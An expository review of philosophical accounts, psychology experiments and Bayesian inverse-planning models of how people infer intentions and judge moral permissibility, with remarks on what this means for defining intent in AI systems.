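# How people infer intentions and judge moral permissibility: computational models, experiments and what they mean for definitions of AI intent

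## What is being judged when people ask whether someone meant to do something?

People who watch someone act usually infer what that person was trying to achieve, and they use that inference to judge whether the act was acceptable. Psychologists study both steps by experiment, and over roughly the last two decades some have built computer models that reproduce people's answers. Philosophers have argued for much longer about what an intention is. More recently, AI researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply to a machine. These groups often use the word "intention" for different things, and some of their disagreements result from this difference.

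In a case adapted from Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya's *Within your rights*, Sam sees early one Sunday that his lawn needs mowing. Mowing later in the day would be inconvenient. He knows that the mower will probably wake the neighbours, and he starts it anyway.

Sam's end, the outcome he wants for its own sake, is a tidy lawn. Running the mower is his means, something he does because it leads to that end. Waking the neighbours is a side effect, an outcome that the agent foresaw but sought neither as an end nor as a means. If Sam also runs over a frog he never saw, that is an accident.

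One way to sort the outcomes is to use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. If the grass had already been short, Sam would have stayed indoors, but if the neighbours had been away, he would still have mowed. So the state of the lawn, not the neighbours' sleep, explains his decision.

In a second version, the neighbours kept Sam up until three with a party, and he mows to wake them. The hour and the noise are the same, so an onlooker would notice no difference. But waking the neighbours is now his goal, the noise is his means, and the neat grass is a welcome side effect. If they had been away, he would have stayed in bed. Onlookers have to infer his goal, and that inference matters for how they judge him. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects affects people's moral judgments by changing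 what they think the agent intended.

### Plans, purposes and doing things intentionally

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, began with three uses of the word: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. Sam's Sunday can illustrate all three.

If Sam decides on Saturday night to mow in the morning, he intends to mow even while he is asleep. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) treats intentions like this one as parts of plans, which let people coordinate their activities over time and with each other. That role distinguishes intending from wanting. Sam can reasonably want both to mow at seven and to sleep until ten, even though he knows he can't do both, but he can't reasonably intend both.

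Once the mower's engine is running, we can ask what Sam is running it for. The intention with which he acts consists of the outcomes he chose the action to bring about, whether as ends or as means. Anscombe set a strict condition on this kind of intention. Someone who does one thing in order to bring about another must give up that intention if he accepts that the second thing won't happen. If Sam learns that the blade has fallen off, he can no longer claim to be running the mower in order to cut the grass. But he would carry on if he learned that the neighbours sleep with earplugs, because he isn't running it to disturb them.

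The adverb "intentionally" works differently. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where the question asks for the agent's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the agent did not know he was doing it. She adds that one action can have many descriptions, and that the agent may know of it under some but not others. Suppose Sam is cutting the grass, making a racket and upsetting a dog two streets away. He does not know about the dog, so he does not upset it intentionally.

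One of these uses can apply without the others. If Sam oversleeps, he had a plan to mow but did not carry it out. If he had no plan, but noticed the long grass while putting out the rubbish and mowed it, he still mowed intentionally. It is harder to say whether he woke the neighbours intentionally when he had no plan to wake them and did not mow in order to wake them.

Bratman thought that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He describes a marathon runner who expects the race to wear down a pair of sneakers. The runner does not work out ways of wearing them down, or check their condition and adjust the run accordingly, as someone with that aim would. So the runner does not intend to wear them down. Yet if the sneakers are a family heirloom, and the runner consciously notes the damage along the way, Bratman thinks we would say that the runner wore them down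 intentionally. He explains that people use the word "intentionally" partly to pick out conduct for which they may hold someone responsible, and that going ahead despite foreseeing the damage can be enough for that, whatever the person was aiming at.

Another of Bratman's arguments uses a case without side effects. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The player tries for each and, through skill, hits one. It seems clear that the player hit it intentionally. But if this required an intention to hit that target, then by symmetry the player also intended to hit the other one, and intending both would be irrational. Yet trying for both was a sensible way to improve the odds of hitting one. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do that very thing.

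Philosophers disagree about whether a side effect that someone foresees but doesn't aim at is brought about intentionally. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knows that it is poisoned, and says that he didn't care about that, he was only doing his job. This answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by her test the poisoning is not intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a very similar case but concludes that the man poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted the harm.

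Ordinary speakers seem closer to Bratman's view, at least where morality is involved. *On trying to save the simple view* (2006) reports growing evidence that in moral cases people more readily say that an agent brought about an outcome intentionally than that the agent intended it. In a much-discussed case from Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), a company chairman harms the environment while caring only about profit. So someone who is asked whether Sam woke the neighbours intentionally, and then whether he mowed in order to wake them, may well answer yes to the first question and no to the second without being confused.

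### Permissible, wrong, blameworthy, responsible

The wording of the moral question matters just as much. Asking whether Sam was allowed to mow at that hour is a question about permissibility, which presupposes a norm. "Norm" can mean what people usually do (hardly anyone on the street mows before nine) or what they ought to do (nobody should mow before nine). Voiklis and Malle combine both meanings in their account, in which people recognise a norm when enough members of the community follow it and enough of them expect and demand that others follow it too.

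When people judge whether Sam acted wrongly, they judge what he did, taking into account why he did it. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the field, gives the example of a father who hurts his daughter, which is wrong unless he is plucking sea urchin spines out of her foot. Blame is directed at the person, comes in degrees, and can extend to accidents. According to Malle, people who judge an accident consider whether the person could and should have prevented it, so blame also involves counterfactuals. If Sam had honestly believed that the neighbours were away, they might still blame him a little for not checking.

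Responsibility is the most ambiguous of these terms. Saying that Sam is responsible can mean that he caused the noise, that the lawn is his to look after, that he is capable of making moral decisions, or that he deserves blame. The term was common in moral psychology from the 1970s to the 1990s, but Malle reports that researchers have since almost entirely dropped it as a measure because of this ambiguity. When a study reports ratings of responsibility, the exact question participants were asked is worth checking.

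Murray and colleagues tested whether people judge some acts to be wrong but permissible, a combination that sounds contradictory to some people. They used Sam's story and three others in which someone has every right to be selfish, such as an airline passenger who won't change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. Their 311 participants rated the choices on two 100-point scales, one from bad to good and the other from impermissible to permissible. Compared with the average of all the ratings, they rated the selfish choices about 17 points worse and about 9 points more permissible. In later experiments, people's views about individual rights predicted their permissibility ratings, while their views of the person's character predicted how wrong or bad they found the act.

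Malle lists several other studies in which ratings of wrongness and permissibility hardly differed, and suspects their method is the reason. The stories described acts already done, which may lead people to hear "permissible" as "not wrong", and the answers were on graded scales, although people tend to treat permissibility as a yes-or-no matter. Malle also cites an experiment with yes-or-no questions about diverting a runaway trolley, which saves several people and kills one. In one group, 65% called the diversion permissible. If "wrong" simply meant "impermissible", about 35% of a second group should have called it wrong, but 49% did.

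Murray and colleagues instead attribute the missing gap to the stories, few of which involve a person who is within their rights and still behaves badly. Their experiment used sliders and completed acts, the two features Malle suspects are responsible, but still found the gap. This favours their explanation, at least for small everyday wrongs.

### Stories and animations

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, short written stories that participants answer questions about. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) is an especially clear example. In its story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. In some versions she wants to burn her partner's hand, and in others she only wants to weld. She either believes that the heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner's hand, or believes that it won't. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time.

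Combining these facts in every possible way gives eight versions of the story. Cushman wrote eight such stories, and each online participant read one version of each. Participants judged how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved or how much punishment the agent deserved, with a separate group of 160 people for each question. Because the versions of a story differ only in these facts, differences in the ratings show how much each fact affects people's judgments. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each fact explained.

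| Question to participants | Agent believed harm would follow | Agent wanted harm | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgments of permissibility and wrongness are very similar in these data, and luck has little effect on either. Luck affects judgments of blame and punishment considerably more. The version in which Jenny expects the burn but does not want it has the same structure as Sam's Sunday. The belief column shows that belief counted for more than desire on every question, so these participants were far from excusing a harm just because the agent did not want it.

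Cushman's readers did not have to infer what Jenny had in mind, because the text stated it. Nobody provides such statements outside experiments, and animated-scene studies leave them out too. Participants watch a simple figure move, for instance around a wall towards one of several objects, and then rate what its goal was or what it must have believed. These studies test how people infer mental states from behaviour, which Jenny's story does not, but the experimenter has less control over what each viewer takes the figure to believe and want.

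Both methods are far removed from real disputes. In a recent review, *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) warn that most experiments use simplified, easily interpreted materials such as vignettes, cartoons and puppets, whereas real wrongdoing is often subtle and ambiguous. Inferring mental states is then harder, so they expect mental states to influence judgment less. If they are right, the belief and desire columns above overstate how much beliefs and desires affect everyday judgments.

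### Predicting what people say and defining what intention is

A researcher can build a model to predict such ratings and test it by checking whether its answers match the ones people give. If people's dislike of Sam biases their judgment of what he intended, a good model of their judgments will have the same bias.

A definition of intention, by contrast, states what must be true of an agent for it to intend an outcome, and survey results alone cannot refute it.

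A definition of intention is easily confused with a model of how people judge it, because one formula can serve as both. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues define intended outcomes, roughly, as those without which the agent would have chosen differently. By this definition, someone who pollutes a little on a trip to buy groceries intends to get the groceries but not to pollute. They then put the formula inside a larger model of how observers reason and compare the model's output with people's answers about whether a man acted "in order to" kill or save someone. The close match is evidence that people apply something like this test when they hear that question. It is much weaker evidence about what intention is, and it doesn't show how well the formula would predict people's answers if the question used the word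 "intentionally".

Knobe wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", because people might call a side effect intentional when it is truly unintentional. He did think that ordinary usage offers some guidance, and the philosopher Alfred Mele followed it. Mele had held that it is always wrong to say that someone brought about a side effect intentionally, but he withdrew this view in response to an early version of Knobe's paper.

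Anyone defining intent for an AI system has to decide which of these jobs the definition is meant to do. Suppose a definition classes Sam's waking the neighbours as a side effect he did not intend, but most people in a survey say he woke them intentionally. The definition has failed to predict how people use "intentionally", but it may still be right about the intention with which Sam acted, since the survey did not ask about that.

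## What do people require before they call an action intentional?

Whether Sam woke his neighbours intentionally depends partly on what people require before they call an action intentional. Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe investigated these requirements in 1997, and *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes their experiments in detail. In the first experiment, participants read descriptions of 20 behaviours and rated each from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely intentional). About half of them first read a definition saying that a person acts intentionally if she has a reason for what she does and chooses to do it. The definition did not affect how well participants agreed with each other, which suggests that they were already using a shared concept of intentional action.

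The ratings of any two participants correlated at 0.64 on average, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that they were unrelated. Malle and Nelson also give a reliability of 0.99, but that figure describes the average of the whole group and goes up with the number of raters, so 0.64 is the better guide to how closely two people's judgments of the same act would match. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the rating experiment with 46 people and then with 817, and again found high agreement and no sign that the definition mattered.

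Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Twenty of them gave only synonyms, such as "on purpose". The rest mostly mentioned one or two of four components, and nobody listed all four. A fifth component, skill, emerged only in later experiments.

| Component | What the agent needs | Share of definitions that mention it |
|---|---|---|
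| Desire | A wish for some outcome | 27% |
| Belief | Thoughts beforehand about the act or its consequences | 39% |
| Intention | A decision or plan to perform the act | 51% |
| Awareness | Knowing what one is doing while doing it | 23% |
| Skill | The ability to carry out the act | None |

An agent who wants an outcome and believes an action will lead to it forms an intention to perform that action. If the agent then carries out the intention with skill and awareness, people call the action intentional. On this model, an agent needs skill to do something intentionally but not to try to do it.

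Malle and Knobe gave participants a story about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will see a film. When David wanted to see the film and knew that tails meant going, 81% said that he tried to make the coin land on tails. With the desire alone the figure was 21%, and with the belief alone it was 31%. If David had learned to get the side he wanted almost every time, 76% said that he made the coin land on tails *intentionally*, but if he did no better than chance, only 3% did. So most people think that David, without this skill, can flip the coin with the intention of getting tails and succeed, yet not have done it intentionally. Conversely, Bratman's marathon runner wears down his shoes intentionally without intending to.

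These judgments also fit Anscombe's idea that an action is intentional when asking "Why?" means asking for the agent's reasons. Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, had one group of students rate how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group explain them. The first group's ratings predicted almost perfectly whether the second group would cite the agent's reasons or mere causes. Malle then gave participants an explanation for an ambiguous behaviour, Anne driving above the speed limit. Those who read a reason thought she did it intentionally, and those who read a mere cause thought she didn't.

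### Skill and luck

*Intentional action in folk psychology* (Knobe, 2003) includes a story about Jake, who can win a rifle contest only by hitting the bull's-eye. In one version, Jake is an expert and fires a perfect shot. In the other, he is a poor marksman whose hand slips on the barrel, and the shot goes wild but still hits the bull's-eye. *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021) reports that 79% of participants said the expert hit the bull's-eye intentionally, and 28% said the poor marksman did.

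Knobe also wrote versions in which Jake shoots his aunt to inherit her money. Luck mattered much less in these versions. Most people said Jake killed her intentionally even when his hand slipped and the shot went wild.

Luck affects judgments of intentional action even where there is no skill to exercise, so a lack of skill can't fully explain judgments about the lucky bull's-eye. *Luck and intentional action* (Quillien, 2026) describes experiments by Ericson and colleagues with machines that dispense gumballs at random. Two children each want a pink gumball and get one. People are more willing to say that a child got it intentionally if her machine held mostly pink gumballs. They are also more willing to say so if she chose her machine over a worse one that held mostly grey gumballs.

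People may require that the agent knew how to bring the outcome about. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) tested this with stories about mistakes that cancel out. In one, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague has won a promotion. He wrongly believes that Ed won it and that a certain email address is Ed's. The address belongs to Susan, who did get the promotion, so his message reaches the right person. On a scale from −50 to 50, average agreement that the agent acted intentionally fell from 43 in versions where the beliefs were sound to about −10 in the lucky versions. Agreement that the agent knew how to do it fell from 40 to 4. Part of the drop may have occurred because some participants took "the person who got the promotion" to mean Susan, whom Alvin never meant to email.

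### Wanting as a cause

Quillien and German propose replacing the list of components with a single idea, that in ordinary usage an agent did something intentionally to the extent that it depended causally on the agent's attitude towards it. By "attitude" they mean the value the agent places on an outcome, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Because this is broader than desire, they can apply the definition to side effects that the agent did not care about.

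The attitude also has to cause the outcome in the usual way. Together with the agent's beliefs, it makes one action look better than the alternatives, and the agent chooses that action, which brings about the outcome. Quillien and German imagine a king whose advisers learn from a brain sensor that he would favour a bridge and build it without asking him. The king's wish caused the bridge to be built, but he made no decision, so it sounds wrong to say that he built it intentionally.

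On this account, people don't need a separate rule about belief. If Anne thinks that opening the window makes no difference to how much light comes in, her liking for sunlight can't affect whether she opens it. The definition is short partly because it relies on abilities people already have for reasoning about minds and causes. Quillien and German think it would be very hard to teach the concept to an AI system that lacked these abilities.

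The word "causally" also needs explaining, because people treat causation as a matter of degree. When lightning starts a forest fire, the fire needs both the lightning and oxygen, yet people name the lightning as the cause. Quillien and German explain this by proposing that people imagine alternative ways the event could have gone, mostly normal ones, and regard a factor as a cause to the extent that it correlates with the effect across them. Nearly all the imagined forests have oxygen but hardly any are burning, so oxygen correlates with fire much more weakly than lightning does.

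The same reasoning applies to Jake. Suppose someone imagines 20 ways the contest could have gone, including 10 in which Jake wants to hit the bull's-eye. The table gives invented counts for this case and two variations.

| Case | Wants to, hits | Wants to, misses | Doesn't want to, hits | Doesn't want to, misses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Novice | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0.23 |
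| Novice whose desire is unusual | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90 | 0.30 |
| Novice with an easier target | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.58 |

The correlation is (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)], where a, b, c and d are the four counts from left to right. Jake never hits the target without wanting to, so his desire is a cause in every row under an all-or-nothing test. The graded measure separates the expert from the novice, as participants did.

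Quillien and German admit that the aunt story is harder for the theory. Wanting to murder one's aunt is abnormal, so people readily imagine a Jake without that desire, which should make the desire look like a stronger cause. But they can also readily imagine the wild shot missing, which should make the desire look like a weaker cause. Current models of causal judgment don't settle which effect is larger. In the table, imagining many more alternatives in which Jake lacks the desire raises the correlation only from 0.23 to 0.30, while making the target easier raises it to 0.58. Guglielmo and Malle (2010) had already suggested that participants may think a person is easier to hit than a bull's-eye, in which case Knobe's two stories differ in difficulty as well as morality. These calculations are simpler than the published models, but they suggest that difficulty could account for a good part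 of the result.

### Testing the causal definition

Quillien and German first tested 19 statements about a woman called Anne, including that she was sweating, stole a pound of peaches and watered her new plants. Half of their 195 participants rated how intentional each thing was, and the other half rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings of the statements correlated at 0.96. The match is very close, but the test is not demanding, because sweating would also rank near the bottom and watering the plants near the top under Malle and Knobe's five components.

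Their second study used an abnormal causal route. Alice is driving to a shop to buy a gun so that she can kill Bob, and someone steps into the road. In one version she sees that it is Bob and accelerates. In the other she doesn't recognise him and brakes too late. Bob dies in both versions, and would have lived if Alice had not wanted to kill him, because she would not have been driving there. Average agreement that she killed him intentionally was 6.78 out of 7 in the first version and 2.76 in the second. Agreement that her desire caused his death also fell, from 6.17 to 3.48. The accident is therefore a weak counterexample to a causal definition if "cause" has its everyday meaning. It doesn't count against the five components either, because Alice was unaware that she was killing Bob.

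Cases where the agent doubts he will succeed are a better way to tell the two accounts apart. In a story by Mele and Cushman, friends convince Earl, a powerful bowler, that the pins in front of him are heavy metal and will almost certainly stay up. He wants to knock them down, bowls as hard as he can, and succeeds because the pins are actually wooden. Quillien and German tested this story and two of their own with 66 participants. Average agreement was only 2.24 out of 7 that the agent believed he would succeed, but 4.64 that he acted intentionally and 4.88 that the outcome happened because he wanted it to.

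This counts against any rule that the agent must expect to succeed, although the sample was small and 4.64 is not far above the midpoint. One of the stories is also a problem for Quillien and German's definition. A gunman who is convinced that his rifle is empty pulls the trigger to release his anger, and kills his victim with a forgotten bullet. The definition requires him to have thought there was at least some chance of killing her. Quillien and German reply that even a remote chance would stop most people, so firing shows how little he valued her life.

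Study 6 used a case in which judgments of cause and of intention should differ. In its scenario, office workers have brain chips linked to the air conditioning. In one version a worker has to make a mental request to cool the room, and in the other the chip detects that he would like the room cooler and cools it without a request. The 263 participants rated whether the room got cooler because he wanted it to and whether he cooled it intentionally. With requests, the average ratings were almost identical, at 5.22 for cause and 5.26 for intentionality. Without them, the averages were 4.64 for cause and 3.15 for intentionality. This supports the requirement that the attitude cause the outcome through a decision. It also makes it less likely that participants in the other studies interpreted the two questions as the same.

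### Luck again, in 2026

Quillien's newer experiments compare the causal account with two rivals. In one, people ask whether the agent knew how to bring about the outcome. In the other, they ask whether the action made the outcome more probable. In the first experiment, 198 people read all four versions of the rifle story. Low skill reduced their ratings of intentionality and causation, but less so when Jake shot his aunt. Ratings of know-how and probability followed the same pattern, so the pattern fits all three accounts, although causal ratings were the best single predictor of intentionality ratings.

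In the second experiment, Joan wants to kill Bill, who is standing at the end of path eight. She pulls a lever that sends an arrow down one of ten paths at random, and it goes down path eight. Participants agreed that she killed Bill intentionally (6.01 out of 7) but not that she intentionally sent the arrow down path eight (2.62), even though that was the only means of killing him. Quillien again explains the difference with counterfactuals. If Joan had not wanted Bill dead, she would have left the lever alone. If she had wanted the arrow to go down path three instead, she would still have pulled the lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight. Causal ratings showed a similar gap, at 5.39 and 2.68.

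Intentionality and causal ratings did not match in a harmless story in which Sally wins a car on a game show because a machine happens to pick a green ball. Participants rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the ball (2.70 against 2.20), but their causal ratings for the two were practically equal. Quillien accepts that part of the effect may have another source.

In the third experiment, Liz wants a green gumball and presses the button for a container that holds mostly green ones. She either knows what the buttons do or picks one at random, and the machine either works properly or draws from the mostly purple container by mistake. She gets a green gumball in every version. The experiment tested a new prediction: if people care about the link between her desire and the gumball, a malfunction should matter more when she knows what the button does, because otherwise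 her desire did not guide her choice. The 142 participants' ratings of intentionality and causation showed this pattern, but their ratings of know-how and probability did not. Liz's state of mind is the same whether or not the machine malfunctions, so people's judgments of intentionality depended on more than her state of mind.

Causal ratings statistically accounted for between 45% and 64% of the main effects across the three experiments. Quillien cautions that this kind of analysis assumes, and cannot prove, that causal judgments influence judgments of intentionality. Luck may also affect judgments of intentionality in other ways, or the ratings may measure people's causal judgments imprecisely.

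### One concept or several?

Soon after Knobe published the aunt story, Malle observed in *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments* that it raised doubts about whether people have a single concept of intentionality. Nichols and Ulatowski (2007) suggest that "intentionally" sometimes means that the agent had a motive to cause a result, and sometimes that the agent knew the result would follow. Cushman and Mele (2008) also argue for more than one concept. If Nichols and Ulatowski are right, Sam woke his neighbours intentionally in one sense but not the other, and two people who disagree about whether it was intentional may both be correct.

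The high agreement that Malle and Knobe found does not rule this out, because the two meanings would seldom give different answers about everyday behaviour. For example, someone who waters her plants has a motive and knows what will happen, while someone who sweats usually has no motive for it.

The cases of Jake and Earl are more revealing, because both men have a motive and neither knows that he will succeed, yet most people say that Earl acted intentionally and that Jake, who was lucky, did not. A theory with these two meanings has to explain why people would use one for Jake and the other for Earl. Quillien raises this objection to all theories that give "intentional" several meanings, and adds that they don't obviously explain why luck affects causal judgments in the same way. The causal account explains both judgments with one meaning. Earl's desire to knock down the pins led to the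 strike fairly reliably, because he is a strong bowler and the pins were ordinary, whereas Jake's desire to hit the bull's-eye did not reliably lead to his hitting it.

A single causal concept currently explains cases of luck better, though it needs extra assumptions for the aunt and does not fully fit the game show. Most of the evidence consists of averages, which can hide differences in how people use the word "intentional". In the study that included Earl, the intentionality ratings varied widely around an average of 4.64. People could share one concept but disagree about how strong a cause the agent's desire was, or they could have understood the question in different ways. Asking the same people about many cases, and checking whether they fall into groups that each answer consistently, would help to tell these possibilities apart.

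## How can goals and beliefs be inferred from what someone does?

A neighbour who sees Sam mowing at seven has only his behaviour to go on, unlike the readers of a vignette. The leading account of how people infer goals and beliefs from behaviour is inverse planning. The observer assumes that Sam plans more or less rationally, and works backwards from his actions to the goals and beliefs that would make them sensible.

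The assumption that others act efficiently seems to appear early in life. In one kind of experiment, infants get used to seeing one figure hop over a barrier to reach another. When the barrier is removed, they look longer if the figure keeps hopping than if it goes straight across. Developmental psychologists interpret the longer look as surprise at the wasted effort. Bayesian models turn this expectation into probabilities, which researchers can compare with people's ratings.

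### Running a planner backwards

An inverse-planning model contains an ordinary planner, which calculates how good each available action is, given a situation, a goal and the penalty for each action. In a maze, each step might carry a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so the best action is the first step of the shortest path. Modellers usually set this up as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, where those actions lead, and the rewards and penalties.

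Real agents don't always take the best action. Most models therefore use softmax choice, a rule by which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / [sum over every available action a′ of exp(β Q(s, a′, g))]

Here s is the situation, g is the goal and a is the action. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in situation s for an agent with goal g, including later costs and rewards. The softmax parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost always picks the best action.

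Bayes' rule then gets from the action back to the goal:

P(g | s, a) = P(a | s, g) P(g | s) / [sum over every candidate goal g′ of P(a | s, g′) P(g′ | s)]

P(g | s) is the prior, or how likely the goal seemed before the agent acted. The rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the action given that goal, and the denominator rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the possible goals add up to 1.

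Suppose an agent comes to a fork, where a step towards its goal is worth 5 and the other step is worth 3. With β = 1, an agent whose goal lies left steps left with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) = 0.88, and an agent whose goal lies right steps left with probability 0.12. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, one step left raises the probability that the goal lies left to 0.88, and a second step left at a similar fork raises it to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98.

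| β | Goal lies left, after one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With a lower β, the observer learns less from each step, because an erratic agent might have gone that way whatever its goal. At β = 0.5, two steps provide as much evidence as one step at β = 1.

The prior can matter a great deal. If the observer had given a goal on the left a probability of only 0.2, one step left with β = 1 would raise it to 0.65. If an action serves two goals equally well, it provides no evidence about which of them the agent has. Mowing at seven serves both of Sam's possible goals, so an onlooker needs other information, such as whether there was a party next door last night.

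### Mazes, detours and changes of mind

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested the idea with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused in the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each goal was.

Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached faster through the gap. The same detour around a solid wall didn't make that goal seem less likely. So people considered the routes that the dot could have taken but didn't.

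Baker and colleagues compared three inverse-planning models with a simple rule based on movement. One model assumed a single fixed goal, a second let the goal change along the way, and the third allowed a stop elsewhere before the final goal. The movement rule identified the dot's goal as whatever it had last moved towards.

These models differ most when an agent changes direction. Suppose the agent at the fork steps left and then, at the next fork, right. An observer who assumes its goal is fixed will think left and right equally likely, because the two steps cancel out. An observer who assumes a one-in-four chance after each step that the agent picks a new goal at random will put the probability that its goal now lies right at 0.67. An observer who considers only the last step will put it at 0.88.

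In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, on stimuli that Baker and colleagues did not use to fit the models.

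| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Stop on the way | Last movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at the moment of the pause | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new starting place | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the movement rule did almost as well as the best planning model because their predictions were similar on most trials. They differed when the latest steps fitted two goals equally well but the earlier route favoured one of them. On those trials, people used the whole route and rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the movement rule predicted about equal ratings. The third experiment is a harder test of the rule, because predicting a new journey requires some idea of the alien's goal on the previous ones.

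No single planning model matched people's judgments best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues found that the model that best matched people's judgments in each experiment also best explained the dots' movements, so people may choose the kind of goal that fits what they see. That explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the results. The experiments support inverse planning in general more than any particular model of it.

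### Inferring what someone believed

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studies agents who, unlike the alien in the maze, can't see everything. In one scene, a student leaves his office to find lunch and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck parked there, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. People infer that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears.

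To reproduce this inference, a model has to estimate beliefs and desires together. For a single action, the calculation is:

Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D the agent's desires, S the situation and P what the agent perceives. B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after looking, and ∝ means "proportional to". From right to left, the terms are the prior, the probability that the agent would perceive P in S, the probability that perceiving P would change its beliefs from B₀ to B₁, and the softmax probability of A given B₁ and D.

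In the first experiment, 16 participants rated agents' desires and initial beliefs in 73 food-truck scenes. In the second, 176 participants knew which food carts a person preferred but couldn't see where the carts were, so they inferred the locations from the person's path. One rival model assumed that agents already know where everything is, and another assumed that walking takes no effort. A third predicted the ratings directly from cues such as movement towards a truck, without modelling mental states.

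| What participants judged | Full model | Agent knows everything | Walking costs nothing | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Initial beliefs | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Where the carts were | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The cue model matched the full model on beliefs, but it had ten adjustable weights for that experiment, and its predictions mostly fell into two clumps, while people's ratings were more graded. It needed 48 new weights for the carts and still did much worse there. Cues can stand in for reasoning about minds on a particular task, but they don't carry over well to a new one.

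The correlation of 0.91 for desires also needs some care, because the data behind it test the model on something closer to seven cases than 73. The scenes fell into seven types, such as going straight to the nearest truck, or looking behind the building and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no correlation with the desire ratings (0.07), but the ratings hardly varied there, so this is not really a failure of the model.

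### People who plan badly

One objection is that people are often irrational. Baker and colleagues reply that their model describes observers, who may expect others to be rational even when they aren't. They suggest this expectation is why experiments showing irrational choices are so surprising. They also think people probably do plan well when walking to get food, an ancient and familiar problem.

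The reply is sound, but the food-truck study provides little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense. Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenes and excluded five from the analysis because the agent's movements didn't fit any rational plan.

Softmax choice treats mistakes as random slips, but many real mistakes aren't random. Someone who uses up their only key on the first door, and then finds a second door locked, may have had a reason for every step but not thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal planner with one that searches a limited distance ahead, starts acting on a partial plan and replans as it goes. An observer with this model can recognise what a person was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues later used related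 principles to build an assistant that works out what a person wants by combining their ambiguous instructions with their actions.

Limited planning also helps answer the objection that the calculations are too demanding for people. Finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general, and an inverse-planning model has to plan for every combination of goals and beliefs it considers. Baker and colleagues used approximate methods, which work in small scenes. They claim that people's answers are similar to the model's, but not that people calculate them in the same way. An observer could instead guess the student's beliefs, use them to infer his desires, and then revise the beliefs.

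### Costs, rewards and other people

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that even young children assume people choose whatever offers the most reward after subtracting the cost. In its simplest form, the utility U of a plan π is

U(π) = R(final state) − [sum of the costs C of the actions along the way]

and the probability that the agent picks the plan is proportional to exp(U(π) / κ). R is the reward and κ is the amount of noise, so raising κ has the same effect as lowering β. Observers use Bayes' rule to infer the costs and rewards.

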